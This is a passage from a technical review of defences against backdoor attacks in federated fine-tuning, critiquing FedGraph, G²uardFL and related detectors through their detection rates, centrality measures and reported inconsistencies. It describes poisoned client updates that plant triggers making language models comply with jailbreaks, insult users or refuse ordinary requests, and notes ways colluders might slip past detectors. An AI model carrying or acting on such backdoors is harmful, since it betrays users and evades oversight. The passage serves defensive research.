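- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.
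- **Negative sentiment:** the model answers ordinary questions with insults.
- **Refusal:** the model refuses ordinary requests.

Three models, five attacks and four tasks give 60 combinations. Each task had 100 test prompts and 1,000 training examples, except the jailbreak task, which had 420 training examples. With 100 prompts, an attack success rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between defences could be due to chance.

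### Which clients did FedGraph flag?

The main comparison of detection rates covers only one model and one task, LLaMA2 with negative sentiment. The results, in per cent, were:

| Attack | FedGraph TPR | FedGraph FPR | FLAME TPR | FLAME FPR | FreqFed TPR | FreqFed FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.00 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 60.83 | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| VPI | 100.00 | 0.00 | 31.25 | 42.50 | 5.00 | 60.83 |
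| Sleeper | 92.50 | 3.33 | 13.75 | 50.83 | 27.50 | 44.17 |
| CTBA | 97.50 | 1.67 | 31.25 | 40.00 | 1.25 | 62.17 |
| MTBA | 92.50 | 5.00 | 11.25 | 53.33 | 45.00 | 49.50 |
| Average | 95.50 | 2.33 | 19.00 | 49.50 | 23.25 | 51.67 |

(Chen and colleagues give FLAME's average TPR as 15.94 per cent, but their five results average 19.0 per cent. The printed figure is what remains if one of the two results of 31.25 is left out.)

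All three defences removed about four clients per round, but they differed in which ones. Removing four at random would give a TPR and an FPR of 40 per cent. FLAME and FreqFed did worse than that on average, so the malicious share of the accepted updates rose from 40 per cent to about 52 per cent with FLAME and 51 per cent with FreqFed. With FedGraph, it fell to about 3 per cent.

FedGraph's rates are based on fairly little evidence. Its TPR always changes in steps of 2.5 points, which fits 40 decisions per attack, or four malicious clients over ten rounds. If so, it caught 191 of 200 malicious updates and wrongly flagged 7 of 300 honest ones. These 500 decisions are not independent, because the same clients train on the same data in every round.

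The paper gives 20 rounds in the main text and ten in the appendix. FLAME's and FreqFed's TPRs include odd multiples of 1.25 per cent, which fits 20 rounds. Two of FreqFed's false positive rates, 62.17 and 49.50 per cent, do not correspond to a whole number of clients with either number of rounds. These inconsistencies do not come close to explaining a gap of more than 70 points in TPR, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

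### Did the attacks still succeed?

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim that FedGraph reduces the attack success rate to below 10 per cent. Their own results contradict this. With the trigger present, the rate was below 10 per cent in 39 of the 60 combinations. The averages over the three models and five attacks were:

| Task | No defence, without trigger | No defence, with trigger | FedGraph, without trigger | FedGraph, with trigger | FedGraph, highest with trigger |
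|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 40% | 67% | 40% | 41% | 50% |
| Jailbreak | 42% | 41% | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| Negative sentiment | 2% | 42% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Refusal | 1% | 50% | 0% | 3% | 18% |

The way success is counted makes misclassification look like FedGraph's worst failure. The success rate stayed between 29 and 50 per cent in all 15 combinations, but it was just as high without the trigger. The attack counts as successful whenever the model answers "Negative", even when the review is negative and the answer is correct. If 40 per cent of the test reviews were negative, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 40 per cent.

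Fereidooni and colleagues describe the same problem in one of their image tests. The attacker wanted the model to label every image with the trigger as a single class, such as "ship". The test added the trigger to all images, including the roughly 10 per cent that really showed that class, so the measured success rate was 9.9 per cent even without an attack. Ordinary classification errors can also raise the figure when the wrong label happens to be the attacker's.

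The trigger raised misclassification by about 27 points without a defence and by 1 point with FedGraph, so FedGraph removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

In the jailbreak tests, the malicious data made the undefended model about equally compliant with and without the trigger. FedGraph largely prevented this, which suggests that it kept most of the malicious data out. However, the tests provide little evidence about how well it defends against hidden triggers.

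A combination is a real failure if the attack succeeds often only when the trigger is present. On LLaMA2, the Sleeper jailbreak succeeded 21 per cent of the time with the trigger and never without it. In the refusal task on the same model, Sleeper succeeded 15 per cent of the time and VPI 18 per cent with the trigger, and neither succeeded without it. On Mistral, however, the Sleeper jailbreak succeeded 18 per cent of the time with the trigger and 14 per cent without it, which is weak evidence of a backdoor.

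The published detection rates cover only the negative-sentiment task, so it is unclear how the backdoors got through. In that task, FedGraph missed 7.5 per cent of the malicious updates under Sleeper, but the attack never succeeded on LLaMA2, so occasional misses are not always enough to plant a backdoor. FedGraph may have missed more updates in the other two tasks, or the model may have needed fewer malicious updates to learn the behaviour.

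### Did the model still work?

A defence that ruins the model is useless, even if few attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues also tested a standard form of differential privacy, which adds heavy random noise to hide the influence of individual training examples. No attack succeeded, but the model produced nonsense.

Their evidence that FedGraph avoids this problem is hard to interpret. They report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words or word fragments the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 353 with FedGraph, 101,118 with FLAME, 255,749 with no defence and 458,927 with FreqFed. Random guessing would give a perplexity equal to the size of the model's vocabulary, which is at most about 152,000 for these three models. The models trained with FreqFed or no defence therefore did worse than random guessing, and even 353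 is very poor for a modern language model.

The overlap between the models' answers and the reference answers was also close to zero in all four cases. FedGraph scored best, but either the fine-tuning had damaged the models or the measurement went wrong, so the results are only weak evidence that a model trained with FedGraph remains useful.

### Does the graph help beyond ordinary clustering?

The comparison with FLAME is the best evidence that it does. FLAME's filter and FedGraph start from the same cosine similarities and use the same clustering algorithm with the same minimum cluster size. The main difference in detection is that FLAME clusters the updates, while FedGraph clusters the fingerprints.

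Suppose FLAME is clustering updates from ten clients. The four colluders' updates lie within a cosine distance of 0.05 of one another, while every honest update is at least 0.3 from all the others. HDBSCAN merges the colluders first, but a cluster needs at least six members, so the two nearest honest clients are added to the group. The server then accepts these six clients and removes the other four, who are all honest.

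The measured rates fit this pattern closely. Under BadNets, FLAME kept an average of 3.7 malicious and 2.35 honest clients per round, or about six in total. Fingerprints avoid the problem because scattered honest clients all get the same fingerprint, so they form a dense cluster themselves.

Chen and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of language-model updates, which they think makes it hard to tell malicious updates from honest ones. Size alone is not a convincing explanation, because FLAME and FreqFed both blocked backdoors in a word-prediction model with about 20 million parameters, more than the 16.8 million each client trains.

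As another baseline, Chen and colleagues tested whether shorter vectors would be enough. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to describe each update by its coordinates along the few directions in which the updates differ most, then ran HDBSCAN on these coordinates. With the trigger, the attacks succeeded between 25 and 78 per cent of the time, or 62 per cent on average. The paper does not name the task, but attacks on LLaMA2 with no defence had average success rates of 68 per cent on negative sentiment and 61 per cent on refusal, so the baseline probably helped little or not at all.

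Ten updates always fit in a space of nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components would preserve every distance between them exactly. The paper concludes that PCA removes structural information that the detector needs, but it does not state how many components it kept. Even with all nine, HDBSCAN would still be clustering scattered honest updates and a tight group of colluding ones, as in FLAME.

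These tests do not show that the three centrality measures are necessary. FLAME, FreqFed and the PCA baseline all look for a dense majority among the updates. A fairer comparison would include a detector that penalises clients for being too alike, such as FoolsGold, which Chen and colleagues did not include. Simply counting each client's neighbours would also separate the groups in both published examples. The graph clearly adds something to ordinary clustering, but a much simpler use of the same similarities might work as well.

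There do not seem to be any independent tests of FedGraph yet, but a separate group has built a detector on the same premise. In *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026), each client sends only a list of the parameters that changed most in its training. The server measures how much the lists overlap and looks for groups of clients whose lists are suspiciously similar. The method also suits secure aggregation, because the server never sees the values in an individual update.

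Dogani and colleagues also show why attackers might accept the risk of looking alike. In a test with three malicious clients out of ten, when all three used the same kind of trigger, the attack success rate reached 83 per cent by round 5 and nearly 99 per cent by round 9. When each used a different kind, the average success rate was only 33 per cent by round 10.

### How much do the settings matter?

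Chen and colleagues varied the edge threshold in the negative-sentiment task on LLaMA2. The averages over the five attacks were:

| Edge threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 95.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.85 | 94.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.90 | 96.0% | 2.0% |

They describe this as a consistent improvement as the threshold rises, but nearly all of it comes between 0.70 and 0.80. Above 0.80, the results differ by only a few decisions out of 200. Results for individual attacks also vary more than the averages. Under the Sleeper attack, FedGraph caught 97.5 per cent of the malicious clients at a threshold of 0.70, but only 80 per cent at 0.75.

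A threshold of 0.90 did slightly better than the default of 0.80 on both rates, but raising it further would eventually stop helping. If the threshold exceeds the similarity between the colluders, they lose their edges too, so all ten clients have the fingerprint (0, 0, 0) and HDBSCAN cannot tell them apart.

They also varied min_samples, which sets how many close neighbours a point needs before HDBSCAN treats its surroundings as dense. FedGraph uses 1, the most permissive value, because honest updates to language models vary so much.

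| min_samples | TPR | FPR | Attack success rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

With a value of 2, FedGraph caught only one more of the 200 malicious updates than with the default. Detection was worse at 3 and 4. The higher attack success rate at 4 comes mostly from VPI, which succeeded 26 per cent of the time. FedGraph caught 90 per cent of the malicious updates under both VPI and CTBA, but CTBA succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. With 40 decisions, a TPR of 90 per cent means four misses. The average does not distinguish between missing one malicious client in each of four rounds and missing all four colluders in a single round.

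## What do degree, betweenness and closeness each contribute?

FedGraph's fingerprint consists of degree, betweenness and closeness, three measures from the study of social networks, where researchers use them to find the most important people. *Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013) repeats an observation by Linton Freeman, who helped to develop betweenness, that all such measures start from the intuition that the middle node of a star is the most central. In a star, the middle node has an edge to every other node, and there are no other edges. The middle node therefore has the most neighbours (degree), lies on the most shortest paths (betweenness) and is nearest to the other nodes (closeness). Each measure generalises one of these facts to other graphs, where the three can disagree.

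A high value is not suspicious in itself, since FedGraph flags whichever clients differ from the majority.

### Degree

The degree of client i is its number of neighbours:

$$C_D(i)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}1$$

The degree of client i is the size of N(i), the set of clients that have an edge to client i. If four colluders send similar updates that resemble nobody else's, each has a degree of 3.

FedGraph defines a client's degree as its number of neighbours, which ignores how similar they are to it. A client with three neighbours at a similarity of 0.97 and a client with three at 0.81 both have a degree of 3. *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs* (Segarra and Ribeiro, 2014) defines degree as the sum of the edge weights, which would give these clients degrees of 2.91 and 2.43.

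Degree also doesn't measure whether a client's neighbours resemble one another. A member of a clique of four has a degree of 3, and so does a client with three neighbours that are unlike one another.

### Betweenness

Betweenness can tell those two clients apart. It measures how often a client lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$C_B(i)=\sum_{s\neq i\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

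σ_st is the number of shortest paths between clients s and t, and σ_st(i) is the number of those that pass through client i. The sum counts each pair once. The clique member has a betweenness of 0 because its neighbours all have edges to one another. If the other client is the only connection between its three neighbours, its betweenness is 3, one for each pair of neighbours.

A client with high betweenness sends updates similar to those of clients whose own updates differ from one another. Such a client could be an attacker who mixes honest training with a malicious goal, or a general hospital whose patients overlap with those of several specialist clinics.

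If every connected group of clients is a clique, betweenness is 0 for every client. A client has positive betweenness when it has edges to two clients that have no edge to each other.

### Closeness

Closeness is the inverse of a client's total distance to all the others:

$$C_C(i)=\frac{1}{\sum_j d(i,j)}$$

The distance d(i,j) is the length of the shortest path between clients i and j. If every edge has length 1, this is the number of edges on the path.

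Chen and colleagues give this formula, but it does not work when the graph has separate groups. The distance between clients in different groups is infinite, so every client's closeness is 0. Leaving out unreachable clients avoids this, but Boldi and Vigna warn that it strongly favours nodes in small groups. A small clique of colluders would then look more central than a larger honest one.

NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing graphs, has a better correction. If client i can reach r of the other N − 1 clients, the library's default formula is:

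$$C(i)=\frac{r}{N-1}\cdot\frac{r}{\sum_j d(i,j)}$$

The first fraction lowers the score of clients in small groups, and the second is the inverse of a client's average distance to the clients it can reach. An isolated client gets 0. Boldi and Vigna prefer harmonic centrality, which sums 1/d over all other clients, so a client at infinite distance adds 0.

The choice matters for a graph in which six honest clients form one clique and four malicious clients form another:

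| Version of closeness | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formula | 0 | 0 |
| Unreachable clients left out | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| NetworkX default | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| Harmonic centrality | 5 | 3 |

In this graph, NetworkX's closeness value is the degree divided by 9, and harmonic centrality equals the degree. Closeness adds information beyond degree only when some clients are connected through other clients rather than directly.

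### How one edge changes the fingerprints

Adding one edge to this graph, between an honest client H and a malicious client M, shows the effect of such a connection. The example is invented, and its values come from the formulas above with every edge at length 1.

| Client | Degree before | Degree after | Betweenness before | Betweenness after | Closeness before | Closeness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
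| H (honest) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 0.556 | 0.75 |
| Other 5 honest | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.56 |
| M (malicious) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 0.333 | 0.64 |
| Other 3 malicious | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.45 |

Every path between the two groups now runs through H and M. H therefore lies between 20 pairs of clients (five other honest clients × four malicious ones), and M lies between 18 (three other malicious clients × six honest ones).

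Before the edge appears, the six honest clients have identical fingerprints and just meet HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size of six. Afterwards, H's fingerprint is very different from those of the other five, which are now one short of a cluster. The fingerprints nearest to theirs, at a distance of about 2, belong to the three malicious clients with no edge to the honest group. HDBSCAN therefore accepts these five honest and three malicious clients, and flags H and M. The TPR falls from 100 to 25 per cent, and the FPR rises from 0 to 17 per cent.

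An edge between H and M does no harm if the honest clients have no other edges. H then has a degree of 1, a betweenness of 0 and a closeness of 0.25. H is still nearer to the five isolated honest clients, whose fingerprints are all zeros, than to any malicious client. The six honest clients form the cluster, and the server removes all four malicious ones.

### Leaving out one measure at a time

Chen and colleagues tested each measure's contribution with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. They used the negative-sentiment task on LLaMA2:

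| Fingerprint | Average TPR | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 95.5% | 2.33% |
| Without betweenness | 84.5% | 7.33% |
| Without degree | 90.75% | 5.33% |
| Without closeness | 91.5% | 3.5% |

(For the version without closeness, the paper prints averages of 91.0 and 2.5 per cent, but its five results average 91.5 and 3.5.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that betweenness contributes most, followed by degree and then closeness. They also write that removing betweenness had the worst effect under nearly all attacks. The true positive rates for individual attacks do not support this:

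| Attack | All three | Without betweenness | Without degree | Without closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% | 82.5% | 80% | 95% |
| VPI | 100% | 75% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Sleeper | 92.5% | 85% | 95% | 92.5% |
| CTBA | 97.5% | 90% | 100% | 82.5% |
| MTBA | 92.5% | 90% | 86.25% | 90% |

Removing betweenness gave the lowest TPR under only two of the five attacks, VPI and Sleeper. Removing degree lowered TPR more under BadNets and MTBA, but improved detection under Sleeper and CTBA. Removing closeness made little difference except under CTBA, where it lowered TPR by 15 points.

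These differences come from a small number of decisions. Of the 200 malicious updates in 50 rounds, FedGraph caught 191 with the full fingerprint, 169 without betweenness, about 182 without degree and 183 without closeness. Removing betweenness therefore added 22 misses, equivalent to missing all four malicious clients in five or six more rounds. Ten of those 22 came from VPI alone.

If all the decisions were independent, the drop without betweenness would be 3.7 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. The drops without degree and closeness would be less than twice their standard errors. But colluders' fingerprints are nearly identical, so the server probably tends to catch or miss them together. If it always caught or missed them together, there would be only 50 independent results. The drop without betweenness would then be about 1.9 standard errors, and the other two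 drops would each be less than one standard error.

The threshold tests also suggest that swings of this size may be partly noise, because TPR under the Sleeper attack dips at a threshold of 0.75 for no obvious reason. The ablation is reasonable evidence that betweenness helped in this task, but it is not enough to rank degree against closeness.

### Why would betweenness help?

The benefit of betweenness is unclear. It is 0 for every client in both of the examples that Chen and colleagues published, so it does not affect the distances between clients' fingerprints, and removing it would not change either result. Betweenness can make a difference only in rounds when some clients are connected through others rather than directly, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many rounds were like that.

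Their explanation is that malicious clients form tight groups while trying to bridge clusters of honest updates. This could work if all the malicious clients were bridges. Suppose the honest clients form a clique of four and a separate pair, and each of the four malicious clients has an edge to everyone. The fingerprints are then:

| Clients | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest | 7 | 0 | 0.82 |
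| 2 honest | 5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 malicious | 9 | 2 | 1.00 |

Without betweenness, the group of four honest clients is almost equally far from the honest pair (2.004) and the malicious clients (2.008). FedGraph would still identify the honest pair as closer, but only by 0.004. Including betweenness increases the distance to the malicious clients to 2.83, making the honest pair clearly closer.

The explanation does not fit the example with a single bridge. H, which is honest, and M, which is malicious, both have high betweenness, while the other three malicious clients have none. Removing betweenness from the fingerprints raises the TPR from 25 to 75 per cent and leaves the FPR at 17 per cent, because M then joins the five ordinary honest clients in a cluster of six and the server flags H and the other three malicious clients.

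The paper's appendix also contradicts the explanation. It describes the malicious clients in the published examples as having near-zero betweenness and being "structurally peripheral", the opposite of bridges. Other rounds may have had bridges, but without the graphs from those rounds, the explanation is a guess. To test it, Chen and colleagues could count the rounds with nonzero betweenness, check which clients had it, and see whether the extra misses in the ablation came from those rounds.

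### Similar clients may count as far apart

The weights in FedGraph's graph are similarities. Segarra and Ribeiro explain that degree needs similarity weights, whereas closeness and betweenness need dissimilarity weights because they add up the weights along a path to get its length. A program that treats similarity as length would place a nearly identical pair farther apart than a pair that only just passes the threshold.

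FedGraph may do this. The published closeness values are higher than edges of length 1 would give, and the NetworkX formula makes it possible to work out what average length would produce them:

| Clients | Published closeness | Closeness with length 1 | Implied average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, honest | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| First example, malicious | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
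| Second example, malicious | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.97 to 0.98 |

All of the implied lengths are between 0.8 and 1, the same range as the similarities that FedGraph allows for an edge. The malicious clients also have the longer edges, as they would if length were similarity. If length were 1 minus the similarity, no edge could be longer than 0.2, and closeness would be far higher. Using similarity as length is an easy mistake to make, because NetworkX treats whichever edge value the user selects as a distance.

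This is an inference from 14 published numbers, and it does not fit all of them. For it to hold in the first example, two malicious clients would need a similarity of at least 0.99 to each of the other two, whose similarity to each other was only about 0.82. Schubert's triangle inequality rules this out, since two updates that close to a third must have a similarity of at least 0.98. Either the printed values contain an error or the program does something slightly different. Neither the paper nor Chen and colleagues' conference page links to code that could show which is true.

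If the inference is right, the effect on closeness is small in the published examples. When four colluders' similarities rise from 0.8 to 1, their closeness falls from 0.42 to 0.33, still well below the honest clients' values. But FedGraph would lose useful evidence about how tight each group is. If length were defined as 1 minus the similarity, four colluders with similarities of 0.97 would have a closeness of about 11, compared with about 4 for six honest clients with similarities of 0.86. At present, closeness mostly reflects the size of the group, which degree already measures.

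### The scale of the features

The three measures have very different ranges. With ten clients and edges of length 1, degree can be at most 9 and closeness at most 1, but betweenness can reach 36, at the centre of a star graph. With 50 clients, the maximum rises to 49 for degree and 1,176 for betweenness but stays at 1 for closeness.

The scale of each feature matters because HDBSCAN compares fingerprints by distance, normally Euclidean, so the feature with the largest differences dominates. Chen and colleagues' formula for betweenness gives a raw count. By default, NetworkX divides that count by the number of pairs a client could lie between, which is 36 for ten clients. The published degrees are raw counts, but the published betweenness values are all 0, so we cannot tell from them which version FedGraph uses.

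Two invented graphs show how much the choice can matter. One is the graph above with an extra edge between H and M. The other starts again from two separate cliques, but one honest pair, A and B, falls just below the threshold and loses its edge. Applying HDBSCAN's rules to each set of fingerprints gives these results:

| Treatment of the features | Extra edge: TPR | Extra edge: FPR | Missing edge: TPR | Missing edge: FPR |
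|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts for betweenness | 25% | 17% | 0% | 67% |
| Betweenness divided by 36 | 75% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| All three standardised | 25% | 17% | 0% | 67% |
| No betweenness | 75% | 17% | 100% | 0% |

(To standardise a feature, the server subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation.)

Without the edge between A and B, they are connected only through the other four honest clients. The four paths are equally short, so with raw counts each of those clients gets a betweenness of 0.25. This puts A and B at a distance of 1.03 from the other honest clients but only 1.01 from the malicious ones. A and B therefore form a cluster of six with the four malicious clients, and the server removes the other four honest clients. Dividing betweenness by 36 makes the difference of 0.25 negligible, so the six honest clients stay together.

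Standardising, a common way to make features comparable, does not help because it gives every feature the same spread, even one that is 0 for all but a few clients. Small differences in betweenness therefore become large ones.

The result for the missing edge also depends on the four paths being exactly equal in length. If the edges had slightly different lengths, one path would be the shortest, and the client on it would get a betweenness of 1 while the other three got 0. Those three would keep the honest clients in one group, and the server would identify every client correctly even with raw counts.

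Segarra and Ribeiro prove that this sensitivity is a general property of betweenness. They call a centrality measure stable if, for every graph G, there is a constant K_G such that

$$|C^G(x)-C^H(x)|\le K_G\sum_e|W(e)-W'(e)|$$

for every node x and every graph H with the same nodes and edges. W and W′ are the edge weights in the two graphs. Degree is stable with a constant of 1, and the total distance used in closeness is stable with a constant equal to the number of nodes. Betweenness has no such constant. In their example with eight nodes, an arbitrarily small change in the weights reduces one node's betweenness from 9 to 0. They propose an alternative version of betweenness that is stable and held up better against noisy data in their experiments.

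Their result covers changes in edge weights when the edges themselves stay the same. Adding or removing an edge makes even degree jump, but only by 1, whereas a single edge raised H's betweenness from 0 to 20.

The server did at least as well without betweenness in both invented graphs, but did worse without it in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Two small examples cannot overturn a measured result, but they show that the benefit of betweenness may depend on how FedGraph scales it. A more informative ablation would repeat each version with raw and rescaled betweenness over many training runs, and include a fingerprint made of degree alone.

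## Can a neural network learn to find malicious clients in the graph?

Chen and colleagues chose FedGraph's three centrality measures and its edge threshold by hand. A graph neural network instead learns how to describe each node, using both the edges and any other data the server has about the node. Several detectors published since 2023 use such a network to look for malicious clients.

### How information travels along edges

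A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, called the node's attributes. Each layer averages every node's list with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of trainable weights, and applies a simple non-linear function.

Suppose one edge joins clients A and B, another joins B and C, and D has no edges. The only attribute is the length of the client's update. Leaving out the trainable weights, the averaging gives these values:

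| Client | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| C | 9 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| D | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

C and D start with the same value but end up with very different ones because only C has a neighbour. After two layers, A's value also depends on C's, although no edge joins A and C. This averaging can hurt a detector. If C is malicious, averaging with its honest neighbour has made it look more like an honest client.

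An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In a graph autoencoder, the encoder reduces each node i to a short list of numbers, z_i. The decoder uses these lists to estimate the probability of an edge between each pair:

$$\hat{A}_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i\cdot z_j}}$$

If z_i · z_j is 3, the estimated probability of an edge is 95 per cent. If the edge exists, the penalty is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the product is −1.4, the probability is 20 per cent and the penalty for an existing edge is about 1.6. A node's reconstruction error is its average penalty over all its pairs.

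The network can use only a few numbers to represent each node, so it has to learn patterns that many nodes share, and a node that breaks those patterns tends to have a high reconstruction error. Using this error to find attackers again assumes that attackers are outliers, but colluders who form a regular pattern of their own may be easy to reconstruct.

The method also works without a graph. In *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025), the server trains an autoencoder on models it already considers reliable, then flags every client whose error is above the average. Unless all the errors are equal, at least one is above average, so this rule flags a client even when none is malicious.

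### G²uardFL step by step

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *G²uardFL*, use a graph autoencoder to sort clients into groups, but they do not use the reconstruction error to judge individual clients. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It summarises each client's model and update in 19 statistics, such as the mean, the length and the largest entry, and adds 29 more for every layer.
2. It compares each pair of clients in three ways: by the cosine similarity of their models, by the difference in the models' lengths and by the difference in the updates' lengths. The average of the three rescaled results is the edge weight.
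3. It blends the new attributes and edges with those from earlier rounds.
4. It trains a two-layer encoder to rebuild the edges from 32 numbers per client, and then to place clients in clusters as well.
5. It chooses one cluster as honest and one as malicious, using each cluster's size and its members' past record.
6. It drops doubtful members of the honest cluster and shortens any update longer than a running average of the median length.
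7. It averages the remaining honest updates and moves the model slightly away from the malicious cluster's average, to remove backdoors planted in earlier rounds.

The three comparisons correspond to three kinds of attack. Some malicious models point in an unusual direction, and others are unusually long. In the third kind of attack, the attackers keep their models at a fixed small distance from the shared model to avoid detection, so their updates have nearly equal lengths.

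The past record in step 5 is a "benign score" for each client, which the server raises when it accepts the client and lowers when it puts the client in the malicious cluster. A cluster's total score is 0.3 times its share of the round's clients, plus its members' average benign score. If a round has six malicious clients with an average of −0.4 and four honest ones with an average of 0.4, the totals are −0.22 and 0.52. The server therefore trusts the smaller, honest cluster, whereas FLAME would accept the larger one.

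This matters when the server samples clients at random. In the main experiments, 50 of 200 clients were malicious and ten took part in each round. Malicious clients would be a majority in about ten of 600 rounds. Any two clients would take part together only about once in 440 rounds, so the blended edges contain almost no history, and it has to come from the benign scores instead.

Several of the printed formulas do not match their descriptions. The formula for edge weights gives dissimilar pairs a weight of 1 and very similar pairs about 0.37, the reverse of what Yu and colleagues intend. The averaging formula gives more weight to clients far from the centre of their cluster, although the text describes the opposite. The benign scores start at random values around zero, and the update formula cannot change a score's sign, so an honest client that starts with a negative score keeps one however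 often the server accepts it. The scores can still separate honest from malicious clients on average, and the code behind the experiments may be correct, but someone who implemented the paper as written would get a different detector.

### What G²uardFL achieved

Yu and colleagues tested G²uardFL on handwritten digits, small colour photographs, the sentiment of tweets and next-word prediction on Reddit comments. Half of each malicious client's data contained the backdoor. In the photographs, for example, the attacker wanted the model to classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The attack success rates were:

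| Task | No attack | Attack, no defence | Best other defence | G²uardFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 9.6% | 98.2% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Photographs | 9.9% | 96.2% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| Tweets | 19.8% | 100.0% | 27.7% | 7.9% |
| Reddit | 0.0% | 100.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

G²uardFL brought the rate down to about the level of a model that nobody had attacked, or below it. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was at most 2.5 points lower than without an attack. (The abstract gives the best other defence a "primary task performance" of 19.54 per cent on the photographs, but that figure is its attack success rate. Its accuracy was 73.58 per cent, slightly above G²uardFL's 73.05.)

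The encoder trains on the current round's graph, so it needs no labelled attacks. Every attack is therefore new to the network, although Yu and colleagues designed the edges with known attacks in mind. They tested six published attacks. The most successful, in which each colluder plants a different part of the trigger, worked about 18 per cent of the time on both image tasks despite the defence. Attackers who varied the amount of poisoned data, added noise to their models or attacked only half of the time succeeded no more than 11 per cent of the time. None of these attackers adjusted their updates to imitate honest clients' attributes, which would be a more direct way to deceive the encoder.

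On the photographs, the attack succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time when up to 35 per cent of clients were malicious, and 14 to 17 per cent of the time when 40 to 50 per cent were. At 55 per cent it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent without a defence. Very uneven data also weakened the defence. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, which left more than 40 per cent of clients with only one tweet to train on, the backdoor in the tweets task worked 44 per cent of the time.

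### Does the neural network make the difference?

Yu and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and recall, which is the same as TPR. If a quarter of the updates were malicious, as in the main setting, these figures imply the following rates:

| Detector | Digits, TPR | Digits, FPR | Photographs, TPR | Photographs, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 87% | 26% | 53% | 38% |
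| DeepSight | 97% | 1% | 90% | 5% |
| G²uardFL | 83% | 8% | 68% | 2% |
| G²uardFL without step 7 | 94% | 4% | 98% | 3% |

DeepSight, which compares the structure, weights and outputs of clients' models, detected more malicious clients than the full G²uardFL did. But the backdoor still worked 99 per cent of the time on digits and 73 per cent of the time on photographs when DeepSight was used. Yu and colleagues attribute G²uardFL's better protection to step 7. They think this step also makes malicious models look more like honest ones, which would explain why G²uardFL detected fewer of them.

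G²uardFL's false positive rates probably don't count many of the honest clients it excludes. Step 6 drops members of the honest cluster whose benign scores are in the lowest quarter or whose distances from the centre are in the highest quarter. In a cluster of eight honest clients, that removes two to four. A false positive rate of 2 per cent is possible only if the count is limited to honest clients placed in the malicious cluster.

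Removing step 7 made little difference on images when clients had similar data. When their data differed greatly (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05), removing it raised the attack success rate from 1 to 79 per cent on photographs and from 0 to 84 per cent on Reddit. This effect is surprisingly large, because step 7 changes the round's movement by at most about 1.4 per cent if the typical update has length 1. An independent test of this step would be valuable.

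The experiments do not show that the neural network is necessary, because Yu and colleagues did not try clustering the same attributes without it. One of their tests suggests that much of the graph is dispensable too. When the server blends new attributes and edges with old ones, the new ones each have a weight of 0.1 by default, and the attack success rate is 1.7 per cent. Setting the weight for edges to 0 should stop the server from using new edges, but the rate fell to 0 per cent. Setting the weight for attributes to 0 left it at 1.7 per cent. If 0 instead meant no blending, the test would suggest that the blending is unnecessary. Either way, clipping long updates may account for part of G²uardFL's success.

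All the attacks began after the model had converged. Yu and colleagues recommend switching on G²uardFL only at that point, because using it from the start reduced accuracy on photographs from 81.8 to 77.7 per cent. Following this advice leaves the server unprotected for most of training.

There do not seem to be any independent tests of G²uardFL. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, retested two competing defences, DeepSight and FLAME, on handwritten characters. DeepSight caught 94 per cent of malicious clients under three of five attacks but only 31 per cent under the attack it handled worst, and it wrongly flagged 26 per cent of honest clients. FLAME caught between 1 and 79 per cent of malicious clients. Detection rates from one set of experiments may therefore not predict those from another, and this could be equally true of G²uardFL.

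### Hyperedges for language models

An edge joins two nodes, whereas a hyperedge can join any number. Three edges between A, B and C show that each pair is alike, but not whether all three have the same thing in common. A hyperedge can record all three as one group.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, use hyperedges in HMP-GAE, a detector for language models that clients fine-tune with LoRA. In each round, the server does the following:

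1. It multiplies each client's two thin LoRA matrices to recover the change in the full weights. Comparing the thin matrices directly can mislead, because doubling one and halving the other leaves their product unchanged.
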